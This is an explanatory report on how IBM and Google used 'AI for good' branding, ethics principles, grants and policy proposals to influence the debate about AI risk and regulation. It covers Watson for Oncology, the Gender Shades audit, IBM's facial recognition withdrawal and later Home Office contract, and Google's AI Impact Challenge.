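# How firms have used beneficial-AI branding to influence the debate about AI risk

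## What is beneficial-AI branding, and how could it affect the debate about risk?

Beneficial-AI branding is a firm's use of communication, funding or partnerships to present artificial intelligence (AI) in general, or its own AI, as good for society. IBM, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies have done this since the mid-2010s through advertisements, grants, ethics programmes and industry bodies. Much of it is labelled "AI for good" or "AI for social good", which covers projects that apply AI to health, disaster relief, conservation and similar aims.

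Over the same years, a public, scientific and political debate has grown about what harm AI may do and what should be done about it. This risk debate covers harms ranging from biased software and lost jobs to the loss of human control over advanced systems. Critics hold that the branding has tilted the debate in the industry's favour by calming the public, drawing researchers towards comfortable questions and persuading lawmakers to hold back.

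Beneficial-AI branding takes the form of communications, partnerships and funded initiatives. Communications are what a firm says about AI in advertisements, speeches, books and published principles. Google posted a list of seven AI principles that opened with "Be Socially Beneficial", and Microsoft published a book, *The Future Computed*, calling for "human-centered" AI. *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, a sceptical opinion article by Obradovich, Powers and colleagues written in the year Google's list appeared, cites both examples. Partnerships join the firm's name to that of a university, charity or government body. The US National Science Foundation, a government funder of research, announced a partnership with Amazon in which each committed up to $10 million over three years to work on fairness in AI. Funded initiatives are gifts and grants, such as the $7.5 million that Facebook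 gave the Technical University of Munich in 2019 for a new AI ethics centre. Parviainen's *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* (2024) describes both the Amazon and Facebook deals. The three forms overlap, since a grant usually comes with a press release, but they influence different people. An advertisement reaches the general public, a partnership lets the firm benefit from its partner's reputation, and a grant changes what its recipient can afford to do.

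### What the critics' terms assume about intent

A firm can use beneficial-AI branding honestly or dishonestly, and for any motive. Critics prefer more accusatory terms, and what an accuser has to show depends on the term.

Ethics washing means displaying concern for ethics instead of changing conduct or accepting binding rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for firms that pose as guardians of ethics, transparency or safety without taking meaningful action. An outsider can check this by comparing a firm's promises with its conduct. Some writers apply the term only to firms that publish principles in order to improve their reputation or prevent legislation. A company whose executives sincerely believe in their principles but never apply them would fit the first definition, because its conduct falls short of its promises, but not the second,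 because it did not intend to deceive anyone.

Machinewashing means misleading the public about how ethical a firm's AI is. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which describes how polluters in the late 1960s and early 1970s advertised themselves as environmentally friendly. Obradovich and colleagues accuse some technology firms of creating "the surface illusion of positive change without the verifiable reality". A firm can do this through words or images, by leaving out information, or through gestures such as setting up an advisory board whose advice isn't binding. Firms can also mislead by accident, but Obradovich and colleagues call greenwashing cynical, and people who use the term "machinewashing" are normally alleging a deliberate strategy. That is harder to prove than a gap between what a firm promises and what it does.

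Regulatory capture, an older idea, occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler formalised the theory in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts his argument that industries generally acquire their own regulation and benefit most from it. The paper expects this tendency to be stronger where technology moves fast, firms know more than their regulators and a few companies hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI. Stigler's followers worried mainly about established firms welcoming strict rules to keep rivals out. Later scholars added "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or prevented. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and most interviewees feared weak regulation or none.

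Definitions of regulatory capture differ in how much intent they require. Under the strictest, from Carpenter and Moss (2014) in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, "the intent and action of the industry itself" must repeatedly direct regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry. Wallach quotes this wording in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book. Wei and colleagues require a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that brought it about. Shapiro (2012) sets a lower standard in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*. He would presume capture if an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated firms favour, and leave the agency to defend itself.

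Firms can influence regulators without corrupting them. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes regulators who adopt the industry's view of the world because they mix with its people and defer to its leading figures. These regulators may still believe they are serving the public.

All these definitions except Shapiro's shortcut share a problem, which is that somebody has to define the public interest. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. According to Wallach, Carpenter and Moss admit in a footnote that probably no historical case meets their definition without controversy.

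Epistemic capture is industry influence over the research and reporting that the public and regulators rely on. Birhane and colleagues divide it into academic capture and media capture. They believe that much of it is deliberate, and compare it with the conduct of tobacco and oil companies. But it can also happen without a plan. If firms fund research on the questions that interest them, and reporters quote whoever responds, public knowledge will lean towards the industry.

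People can also use these terms to attack opponents. Wallach objects that a claim of capture lets people present an accusation of bad faith as neutral social science, and avoid arguing about whether the policy was wrong. In AI, companies make such claims too. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these complaints, which suit the complaining firm's business interests.

### From a message to a decision

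Any claim that branding influenced the risk debate depends on a chain with three links:

1. A message or a grant reaches an audience.
2. It changes what the audience believes, or what the audience puts on its agenda.
3. Somebody then makes a different decision from the one they would otherwise have made.

The decision may be a vote in a legislature, an editor's choice of story or a student's choice of thesis. The second link does not always involve a change of mind. A legislator may still think that facial recognition is dangerous but give the committee's one free afternoon to AI in hospitals, because everyone has been talking about hospitals. Similarly, money can change a field's research agenda, the set of questions that researchers choose to study and funders choose to pay for, without changing any scientist's opinions.

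Branding mostly influences policy indirectly. Wei and colleagues separate direct channels, in which firms deal with policymakers themselves, from indirect ones that run through academics, think tanks, the press, private standard-setters or the public. An indirect channel leads to capture only if those intermediaries then influence policy, which adds a step that can fail. Viewers may forget an advertisement, a professor might have studied the same thing without the grant, or public opinion may soften without changing what the legislature does.

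The third link is the hardest to establish because it depends on what the legislature would have done without the campaign, which nobody can observe. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that his own theory has this problem. He writes that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning that several causes are at work and any one of them might have been enough.

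### What counts as evidence

Four kinds of evidence turn up in arguments about corporate influence. They run here from weakest to strongest.

1. **A record of activity.** This is what the firm said, what it spent and whom it met. Without a record there is nothing to discuss, but it bears only on the start of the chain. Birhane and colleagues sorted capture into 27 mechanisms and looked for them in 100 news articles, and they state plainly that their study does not quantify how far capture occurs.
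2. **Timing.** The campaign begins when a bill appears, or a rule softens after a run of meetings. That makes influence plausible. Large firms run campaigns all the time, however, and legislatures always have bills before them, so some will coincide by chance.
3. **Stated intent.** A memo or a speech shows that somebody at the firm hoped to move policy. It does not show that they managed it.
4. **An effect measured against a comparison.** The comparison may be people who did not see the advertisement, researchers who did not get the grant, or a state where the firm ran no campaign. Only this kind speaks to what would otherwise have happened.

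Carpenter and Moss compare the weaker kinds of evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father is murdered. Detectives should certainly talk to the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone.

Carpenter and Moss's example of stated intent is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law under which the Interstate Commerce Commission supervised the railroads. He wrote that the Commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, though its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the Commission to lean further towards the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one interested observer expected.

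A match between what an industry wanted and what it got is also weaker evidence of the industry's influence than it looks. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, Carpenter and Moss (2014) find that generations of research have turned up such matches, but that few studies could rule out other explanations, such as the industry and the public wanting the same thing.

Wallach describes a case in which historical research undermined the inference. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the US broadcast band. Capture theorists later treated the decision as a model case because fewer channels meant fewer competitors for existing stations. But David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the historical record and found that engineers had opposed the wider band for fear of interference, manufacturers because it might make existing sets obsolete, and amateurs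 because they would lose frequencies. Broadcasters were split, and some had been the wider band's strongest supporters.

An invented case shows how activity, timing and intent can all be present without any effect. A company sells software that landlords use to screen tenants. In March, a state senator introduces a bill to require yearly audits of such software. In April, the company announces a $5 million fund for AI that predicts floods and puts up posters about it across the state capital. An executive writes to a colleague that the fund "should help with the audit bill". In June, the committee drops the bill. However, four of the committee's seven members had told the chair in March, before the campaign began, that they would vote no because of the cost. A committee in the neighbouring state, where the company ran no campaign, also dropped a nearly identical bill in June. If the neighbouring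 state had passed its bill, there would be more reason to suspect that the campaign had an effect, but comparing two states could not settle the question.

Such comparisons are often hard to make. A national campaign leaves no unexposed group to compare with, and researchers who measure a change in belief on the day of an experiment seldom check whether it later affects a decision. An effect that nobody has measured may therefore still exist.

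### Innocent explanations

Firms have good reasons, unrelated to the risk debate, to advertise the benefits of AI. Some of the benefits are real. An earlier flood warning is valuable, and a company that already has the engineers and computers may be well placed to produce one. A visible humanitarian project helps to recruit skilled engineers, who can choose among employers, and can keep up the morale of staff who dislike some of the company's other contracts. Emphasising benefits is also ordinary marketing, which can be explained without a political motive. Carmakers, for example, advertise the open road and leave out the accidents. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that the industry takes part in policy "to look good", while others mentioned profit and a wish for predictable rules. Even Parviainen, who thinks that large technology firms use ethics to fend off legislation,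 allows that the intentions behind such programmes may sometimes be "good or innocent".

Even if all that is right, the critics still have a case, because a true claim can draw attention away from risk. An official who reads eleven accurate briefings, ten on the benefits of AI in medicine and one on its errors, will probably find the benefits easier to recall. Shapiro bases his account of "information capture" on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by the information that comes to mind most easily. He cites a study of 39 air-pollution rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which business groups filed an average of 35 comments per rule and public interest groups 2.4. The study found that the agency mostly changed its rules in the direction industry wanted. Shapiro adds that other research could not confirm such a benefit to industry, and he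 calls the evidence mixed.

A shift of attention towards AI's benefits can be helpful or harmful. Accurate news of those benefits will improve people's judgement if they overestimate some danger from AI, and worsen it if they underestimate the danger. Deciding which is happening requires a view of how large the risk is, which is what the risk debate is about.

A company's claims about the benefits of its AI can influence the debate about risk even if they are true and the people making them are sincere. The doctor who runs a company's cancer-screening project may believe every word of the press release, and the company's lobbyist may then give it to a senator as a reason to vote against an audit requirement. According to Kwak, Wall Street similarly gained the cooperation of federal regulators before the crisis of 2007–2008, partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public.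 Many of the people who made that argument may well have believed it.

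## How did IBM present its AI as good, and what did it ask of lawmakers?

IBM built its early message about beneficial AI around Watson, a computer system that became famous in 2011 for beating human champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The company took Watson into medicine and told the public that it would help doctors treat cancer. It later published ethical principles for AI, then proposals for legislation. IBM's business and policy work overlapped in facial recognition. The company sold the technology, argued against banning it, publicly gave it up, and three years later signed a contract to supply it again.

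### What Watson's advertising promised and what hospitals received

IBM ran Watson commercials for years with celebrities such as Serena Williams, Bob Dylan and Jon Hamm. Its best-known medical product, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments for cancer patients. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. One IBM sales representative said the system could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an article in Scientific American by reporters from the health news site STAT, compared these claims with the product as it stood in 2017.

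The reporters found that Watson for Oncology could not discover treatments. It searched published studies for background reading, but its recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The doctors told the software how they would treat patients with given characteristics, and it showed the preferred treatment in green, alternatives in orange and unsuitable options in red. The reporters watched the doctors train it on bladder cancer. The doctors had to pick colours even for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, for whom there was little evidence. The software did not learn from whether patients lived or died. After nearly six years of work, it covered seven types of cancer.

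A product like this could still be useful, because it offered the judgement of leading specialists to hospitals that had few of their own. Many doctors in India and Southeast Asia told the reporters that it saved time and helped more patients get good care. But nobody had shown that patients did better with it. Most of the public research measured how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own doctors. Agreement was as high as 96% for some cancers, but only about 33% in an unpublished Danish study, after which the hospital decided not to buy Watson. Even perfect agreement would only have shown that Watson could match existing care. All but one of the studies came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both.

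Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics, told the reporters that IBM should have had to prove the system safe and effective before selling it. Andrew Norden, who had just left his post as IBM's deputy health chief, disagreed and compared Watson to a parachute, which nobody tests in a randomised trial because its value is obvious. He used Watson's supposed benefit as a reason not to require evidence of it. The comparison is poor because people can see what happens without a parachute, whereas doctors were already choosing treatments without Watson.

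The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, IBM's most prominent hospital partner, gave up on a related project called the "Oncology Expert Advisor". It spent $62 million on the project, including almost $40 million to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, according to CIO, a technology magazine. IBM replied that the university's audit had assessed purchasing practices, not the software. In a statement to Engadget (2017), it pointed to the audit's finding of 90% accuracy in supporting lung cancer decisions. IBM was right about the audit's scope, and the project's failure does not prove the software gave bad advice.

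IBM defended Watson for Oncology again in 2018, after a report that engineers and doctors had trained it on hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data. The company told Fortune (2018) that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. Those figures show how widely hospitals used the products but are weak evidence of how well they worked. By then, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or scaled back their Watson oncology projects, according to MM+M, a medical marketing magazine. The magazine also reported that IBM's health division was unprofitable despite nearly $1 billion in revenue.

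IBM may have oversold Watson out of poor judgement more than deceit. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* reports that, according to current and former insiders, executives from sales and services had dominated IBM's top management. The insiders thought people with experience of building products might have understood that IBM had custom-built Watson for a quiz show. A physician at the company who objected to its plans for cancer treatment recalled, "I was told I didn't understand."

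### From a product to a set of principles

In 2017 IBM's research division launched Science for Social Good, a programme in which its scientists worked with charities and universities on problems such as the opioid epidemic and the spread of Zika. IBM could present these projects as a public service because, unlike Watson for Oncology, they were not for sale.

The company also published its Principles for Trust and Transparency, which make three commitments: AI should augment human intelligence and not replace it, data and insights belong to the client who created them, and AI systems must be transparent and explainable. IBM also sets out what it wants from governments under these headings. It objects to taxing automation in the section on augmenting human intelligence, and in the section on data ownership it supports trade deals that limit laws requiring companies to store data inside a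 country. IBM stated these positions openly, but an official reading the document for its ethics would also have read the company's case on tax and trade.

IBM promised in the principles to make clear "the major sources of data and expertise" behind its AI. Its record on this with Watson for Oncology was mixed. Its press releases named Memorial Sloan Kettering as the system's trainer. Yet a medical director at a Florida hospital told reporters, for an article that appeared in Scientific American, that he described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation". The head of IBM's health division said that the amount of data removed any bias the Sloan Kettering doctors might introduce. That was wrong for Watson for Oncology, which relied on those doctors' preferences. IBM later said that she had meant Watson in general.

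Other parts of the ethics programme are more credible. Green and Lim (2021), in *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI*, describe an internal ethics board, ethics training for all staff and five free software toolkits. One toolkit, AI Fairness 360, contains 70 measures of fairness and 10 methods for reducing bias, and any programmer can download and test it. Green and Lim are sympathetic observers, and Lim worked for the World Economic Forum, which runs several AI ethics projects with IBM. They give no example of the board stopping a sale. They report that IBM thinks the spending is worthwhile partly because better-educated decision-makers will make better decisions about AI's role in society. IBM therefore hoped to influence policymakers through this work, though education is a respectable way to do it.

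### The Gender Shades audit

IBM also sold software that analysed faces. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested whether such products worked equally well for everyone. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled each person as darker- or lighter-skinned using a scale from dermatology. They then asked products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ to classify each face as male or female. The products made these errors:

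| Group | IBM | Microsoft | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 34.7% | 20.8% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 12.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

IBM's product was right 87.9% of the time overall but did much worse on darker-skinned women. The European photographs tended to be sharper, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had good photographs and members with a wide range of skin types. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women there was still 33.1%.

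The test covered guessing a person's gender. Police mostly want to match faces to names, a different task that Buolamwini and Gebru left to future research. Press coverage often confused the two tasks. For example, Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, gave IBM's figures as error rates for "identifying" faces.

IBM responded by trying to improve the technology. A follow-up study in January 2019 found that all three companies had reduced the disparities, as Rivero (2020) recounts in *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program*. That same month, IBM released a million face images meant to help researchers build fairer systems. It had taken them from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the photographers or the people pictured, which caused a new controversy when a reporter discovered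 it in March. In September, IBM quietly removed its face-detection tool from the software services that any developer could buy.

### What "precision regulation" would have required

While IBM was scaling back its own product, it also argued against bans on facial recognition. Several US cities had stopped their governments from using the technology. In a 2019 paper, IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, Christina Montgomery and Ryan Hagemann called blanket bans "neither helpful nor practical". They proposed precision regulation, IBM's term for rules aimed at particular uses of a technology. They argued that it made no sense to treat a smartphone and a police body camera alike. They did want to prohibit mass surveillance and racial profiling.

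The smartphone example does little to discredit the city bans, which Montgomery and Hagemann themselves describe as applying to government use. Residents could still unlock their phones with their faces. The other examples are stronger, because a ban could stop a city from using facial recognition to speed up boarding at an airport it runs or to identify the victims of a natural disaster.

IBM's proposals and a ban on government use would have placed duties on different people:

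| Who | IBM's 2019 proposals | A ban on government use |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Publish regular reports on their use, and have people check the results | Stop using it |
| Social media platforms | Get users' opt-in consent before scanning photos for their faces | No change |
| Shops with signs that analyse faces | Notify customers clearly | No change |
| Exporters | Face controls, especially on systems that search a database for a match | No change |

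IBM's plan would have covered many private companies that city bans did not, but it was much weaker on police use, which the bans were meant to stop. The plan also suited IBM's position in the market, because the duty to obtain consent would fall on whoever used the software, usually the customer, and the strictest consent rule applied to social media companies.

In January 2020 IBM extended the idea to AI in general, writing that it was "past time to move from principles to policy". It proposed real obligations for companies, which would have to appoint an official responsible for AI ethics, assess each system's potential for harm, disclose when they use AI, explain its important decisions and test it for bias. The duties would grow with the risk. For the riskiest uses, companies would have to keep detailed records that an auditor could check.

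The proposals were softer on enforcement. IBM wanted governments to encourage testing for bias "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". Governments would instead recognise common standards and reward companies that adopted them voluntarily, perhaps with a safe harbour (some protection from legal liability). If a bank's lending software met the standard but turned down good applicants because of a fault nobody had tested for, those applicants might recover less in court, depending on how lawmakers wrote the safe harbour. IBM did insist that existing anti-discrimination law should still apply to automated decisions, and in its press release it also accepted government spot checks for higher-risk uses.

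IBM timed the proposals to reach policymakers. It presented them at the World Economic Forum in Davos, on a panel launching its new IBM Policy Lab. The panel included a White House deputy chief of staff. IBM noted in its press release that the European Commission had just promised to legislate on AI within 100 days.

### The survey behind the proposals

IBM supported its case with a poll it had paid for, in which 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred precision regulation. IBM reported that fewer than 10% in either region supported "broad regulation of tech". The question appears in Morning Consult's *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020), which gives results from 3,259 adults in the United States and six European countries.

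Respondents could choose precision regulation, described as "an approach that carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology", or broad regulation, described as "an approach that bans the use of the entire technology", or say they did not know. The question was about technology in general, which few people want to ban. It also omitted the options in between, such as licences, compulsory inspections or a ban on police use alone. Somebody who wanted strict rules for every AI company, but no ban, would have had to choose precision regulation or "don't know". Only 7% of Americans chose the ban, and 31% said they did not know.

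IBM's press release on the results left out the definition of broad regulation as a ban. A legislator reading it could easily have concluded that hardly anyone wanted comprehensive rules for technology companies.

In the same poll, 60% of Americans supported regulating AI, and the same share supported regulating facial recognition. About two-thirds supported testing AI for fairness and security both before and after sale, which was one of IBM's proposals. The poll also gave IBM some support on policing, since 56% trusted law enforcement agencies to use facial recognition responsibly. These answers suggest that people liked the duties IBM proposed, but they are poor evidence that people opposed anything stronger.

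YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025) asked a plainer question and got a different result. It asked American adults whether various industries should face more or less regulation. For AI, 50% answered "much more" and 21% "somewhat more", while 7% wanted less. Opinion may have changed in the five years between the two polls, so comparing them does not show how much of the difference came from IBM's wording. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

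### The withdrawal of June 2020

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, IBM's new chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five Democratic members of Congress. Most of his letter concerned police misconduct and job training. In one paragraph IBM (2020) announced that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". Krishna called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use the technology. He went further than IBM had in its 2019 paper by leaving open whether police should use it; in that paper, IBM had assumed that they would and asked how to supervise them. But he did not ask Congress for a ban or a pause. He also wrote that AI could help police keep people safe, and recommended body cameras and "modern data analytics techniques".

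IBM went further in the press, telling Rivero that it no longer researched, developed, marketed or sold facial recognition to any client, and did not use it. It kept its software for recognising objects, such as crops.

IBM had little business left to give up when it made its announcement in June. It had taken the face-detection tool off public sale nine months earlier, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the decisions had taken months. According to a CNBC report cited by The Jerusalem Post, the business did not bring in significant revenue. The withdrawal was already under way, so the protests can explain only why IBM made the announcement in June.

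Campaigners still welcomed the letter. Buolamwini called it "a bold move in the right direction" and asked IBM to follow it with $1 million for organisations fighting discrimination in technology. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, her co-author on the follow-up study, told Rivero that IBM's stance would affect how the public saw the dangers and make it easier for policymakers to regulate larger suppliers such as Amazon and Microsoft. If she was right, IBM's effort to look responsible made people more worried about a risk, while critics of beneficial-AI branding usually expect the opposite. Within days, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on their own sales to US police, though they may have been responding to the same protests rather than following IBM.

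In September 2020, IBM asked the US government to restrict exports of facial recognition systems that search for one face among many, repeating a request from its 2019 paper, as Shepardson (2020) reported in *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*. In March 2021, the company endorsed a federal policing bill named after George Floyd. In a letter to Congress, IBM's head of government affairs gave four reasons for the endorsement, all about police misconduct and none about facial recognition (Padilla, 2021).

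The withdrawal was later entered for the SABRE Awards, which honour public relations campaigns. The entry, held by the marketing publisher WARC, opens with IBM's belief that AI can make the world better, "but only if society trusts technology as a force for good", and then presents facial recognition as the challenge. Companies routinely enter their announcements for such awards, and an entry written afterwards is not evidence of why executives made the decision. It does show that the withdrawal was also a communications campaign, with public trust in AI as its stated concern.

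### The Home Office contract

In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reports, based on the contract notice, that the work would begin with fingerprints, then add face matching for immigration officials and finally for the police. The platform would compare a photograph with a database of many others. In 2020 IBM had described such systems as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses.

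IBM denied breaking its word. A spokesman told Wilding that the company still did not offer general purpose facial recognition, and that the platform would help officials identify suspects from stored photographs. It could not take in video, which systems typically need to pick faces out of a crowd. But Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International argued that no system for searching many faces is compatible with human rights law, and Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of stepping over George Floyd's memory to win the contract.

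IBM's defence is consistent with its letter to Congress, because a system built for one ministry is arguably not "general purpose", and searching stored photographs for a suspect is different from scanning everybody in a street. But it does not fit IBM's statement to Rivero that it had stopped developing and selling facial recognition for any client. Readers of that statement had no reason to expect an exception for a large government customer.

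IBM's wider position on regulation changed less. In May 2023 Montgomery told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. That September the company urged Congress not to require licences for developing AI. It also argued that developers and users of AI should not be immune from liability, a stricter position than its 2020 proposal for safe harbours. In December it co-founded the AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes openly available AI.

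### Principle or reputation?

Some of IBM's conduct is hard to explain as image management alone. It opposed mass surveillance and racial profiling before the 2020 protests, and its spokesman still cited that position in 2023. Its withdrawal was also broader than those of Amazon and Microsoft, which restricted sales to police but kept selling to other customers. A company that cared only about its image could have adopted their narrower limits after the initial praise.

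Other facts better fit the view that IBM was protecting its reputation. It removed its tool quietly in 2019 and announced its withdrawal in 2020, when many more people were paying attention. The withdrawal was also a weak test of principle, because the product earned little. IBM accepted the Home Office contract, a stronger test because refusing it would have meant giving up significant revenue.

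The best explanation of the whole record is that IBM held a fairly narrow principle and accepted credit for a broader one. It objected to mass surveillance, but it had never ruled out helping the police to match photographs, and it said so openly in its 2019 paper. The campaigners who praised the company in June 2020 thought it had left the business altogether, and IBM's statements to the press had encouraged that belief.

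## What did Google's AI-for-good programme fund, and why did it start?

Google launched AI for Social Good in October 2018, after its employees had pushed it out of a military contract earlier that year. The programme gathered Google's existing humanitarian projects under one name and added a grant competition, the AI Impact Challenge. Through the Challenge, the company's charitable arm, Google.org, gave $25 million to 20 organisations. Several journalists suspected that Google was trying to repair its image. The managers in charge denied this, though a remark by one of them partly supports the journalists' suspicion.

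### From Project Maven to the Impact Challenge

The military contract was part of Project Maven, in which the US Defense Department used AI to analyse drone footage. In spring 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against it, and some resigned. In early June Google said it would finish the contract but not renew it. Within days it published its AI Principles, which listed seven aims and four kinds of AI it promised not to build.

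One of the four promises concerned weapons. Statt, in *Google is hosting a global contest to develop AI*, summarised it as a pledge never to develop AI weaponry. The actual wording, which Google (2019) reprinted in *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*, ruled out only weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them. It is hard to say whether that would have excluded Project Maven, because software that marks vehicles in a drone video does not hurt anyone, but an officer may use its output to choose a target. Google also said it still planned to work with the military.

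In October Google decided not to bid for another Pentagon contract, worth up to $10 billion, after some of its employees protested. *Google to give away $25 million to fund humane AI projects* (Associated Press, 2018) reports that the company concluded the work did not comply with its principles. This is the best evidence that the principles restrained Google, but according to *After Its Tough Year in A.I., Google Is Giving $25 Million* (Detrick, 2018), the company also decided against bidding because it lacked government certifications that some of the work required.

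Three weeks later, on 29 October, the company presented AI for Social Good at an event in Sunnyvale, California. It showed reporters AI that could help diagnose diseases, predict floods and protect endangered species.

### Image repair or an older plan?

Detrick placed the grants in "a string of efforts by Google to clean up its A.I. reputation". SiliconANGLE's *Google to fund AI 'social good' projects with $25M in grants* (2018) suggested that people might see the grants as a public relations move to ease criticism from the public and Google's staff. The Associated Press wrote that the programme aimed to ease concerns that AI would eliminate jobs and perhaps kill people in war. If that was the aim, Google meant the programme to influence the debate about AI risk. But the agency did not attribute this aim to anyone at Google, so it may be the reporter's interpretation.

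Google had just lost much of its employees' goodwill over Project Maven, but Jeff Dean, its head of AI, said that the Challenge was not really a reaction to the controversies. He told reporters that it had "been in the works for quite some time", since before employees objected to the military contract. Irina Kofman, the chief operating officer of Google's AI division, also denied a connection with the bad press. But she added that "social good" projects win goodwill among employees, although they do not drive revenue (Dosu, 2018, *Google's AI Impact Challenge sets aside $25 million for social good projects*).

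Dean's account is plausible because most parts of the programme were older than the protest. Google.org had run its first "Impact Challenge", an open call for charitable projects of all kinds, in 2013. Over seven years it gave $90 million to more than 300 organisations through such calls, according to Google's *Innovating for impact*. Brigitte Hoyer Gosselink, who designed the AI version, had already spent five years at Google.org applying new technology to social problems. Google's rivals had similar programmes. IBM had started Science for Social Good in 2017, and Microsoft had committed $115 million to its AI for Good programme. Google might well have launched something similar without the protest over Project Maven.

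The programme's timing and branding fit the journalists' account better. Google wrote in its launch post, *AI for Social Good*, that it had worked on floods, whales and famine "for the past few years" and was now "unifying these efforts", so the umbrella name was newer than the work. Dean also linked the competition to the AI Principles, according to AI Business (2018), and told reporters that it was important "to show what the potential for AI and machine learning can be". He was describing publicity for AI, though a company can want that even when it has no scandal to distract from.

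Dated internal records could settle most of this. Dean would be right about the programme's origin if Google.org had approved a budget for the Challenge before employees began to object. The journalists would be right about its launch if Google had increased the sum, chosen the umbrella name or set the date in response to the protest. Both could be right, because a company can promote an existing plan more heavily when it needs good news. On the public evidence, that is the most likely explanation. Google.org was still running AI competitions in 2026, which rules out a brief public relations exercise.

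### How the Challenge chose its winners

The Challenge attracted 2,602 applications from 119 countries. A third came from the United States, 19% from Europe, 16% from Asia and 14% from the Middle East and Africa. Google acknowledged that its English-only application form had probably affected this spread. More than a quarter of the proposals were about health, and 16% were about the environment. Most applicants had fewer than 25 employees, and about 40% had never used AI.

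More than 200 experts from inside and outside Google reviewed the proposals against five criteria:

- **Potential for impact:** the project has a clear route to a real social benefit, backed by research.
- **Appropriate use of AI:** AI makes possible a solution that would not otherwise exist.
- **Feasibility:** the team has a realistic plan, suitable data and the right expertise.
- **Scalability:** the project can grow or serve as a model for others.
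- **Responsibility:** the project is consistent with Google's AI Principles, and the team has thought about ethical problems.

Google announced 20 winners in May 2019, about one in every 130 applicants. Nine were American organisations, and the grants averaged $1.25 million. Makerere University in Uganda planned to forecast air pollution in Kampala with cheap sensors. Pennsylvania State University wanted to predict landslides, and HURIDOCS, a Swiss organisation, wanted to help human rights lawyers search case documents.

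Google was frank about the weaknesses of the proposals it received, and its warnings had no equivalent in IBM's advertisements for Watson. Its first finding was that machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) "is not always the right answer". For example, several applicants wanted to use it to match people from an underserved group with legal information. Google's reviewers thought a simple system of fixed rules would be cheaper and quicker to build, and easier to explain. Other teams planned to map earthquake or flood damage from satellite images but had not arranged for any rescue service to use the maps.

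The design of the competition still favoured AI. A charity that could solve its problem with a spreadsheet and more nurses would have failed the second criterion, however many people it helped. The reviewers picked projects for which AI seemed to be the best answer, so the winners cannot show how often that is true of social problems in general. Google also wrote that the submissions "revealed a growing belief in AI" as a tool for tackling social challenges, but some applicants may have proposed using AI mainly because the company was offering $25 million for ideas that used it.

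The winners also received coaching from Google's AI experts, consulting, a place in a six-month training programme, and credits for renting computers from Google Cloud. These credits can bring Google business, because a charity that builds its software on Google Cloud may keep paying for it when the credits run out. But applicants did not have to use Google's tools, as Hoyer Gosselink told Kanter (2018), in *Brigitte Hoyer Gosselink on the Google AI Impact Challenge*. Google.org also asks grantees to release the work it funds as open source, so others can reuse it, including on a competitor's cloud. Winning customers was at most a minor purpose of a programme this small.

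### What became of the grantees

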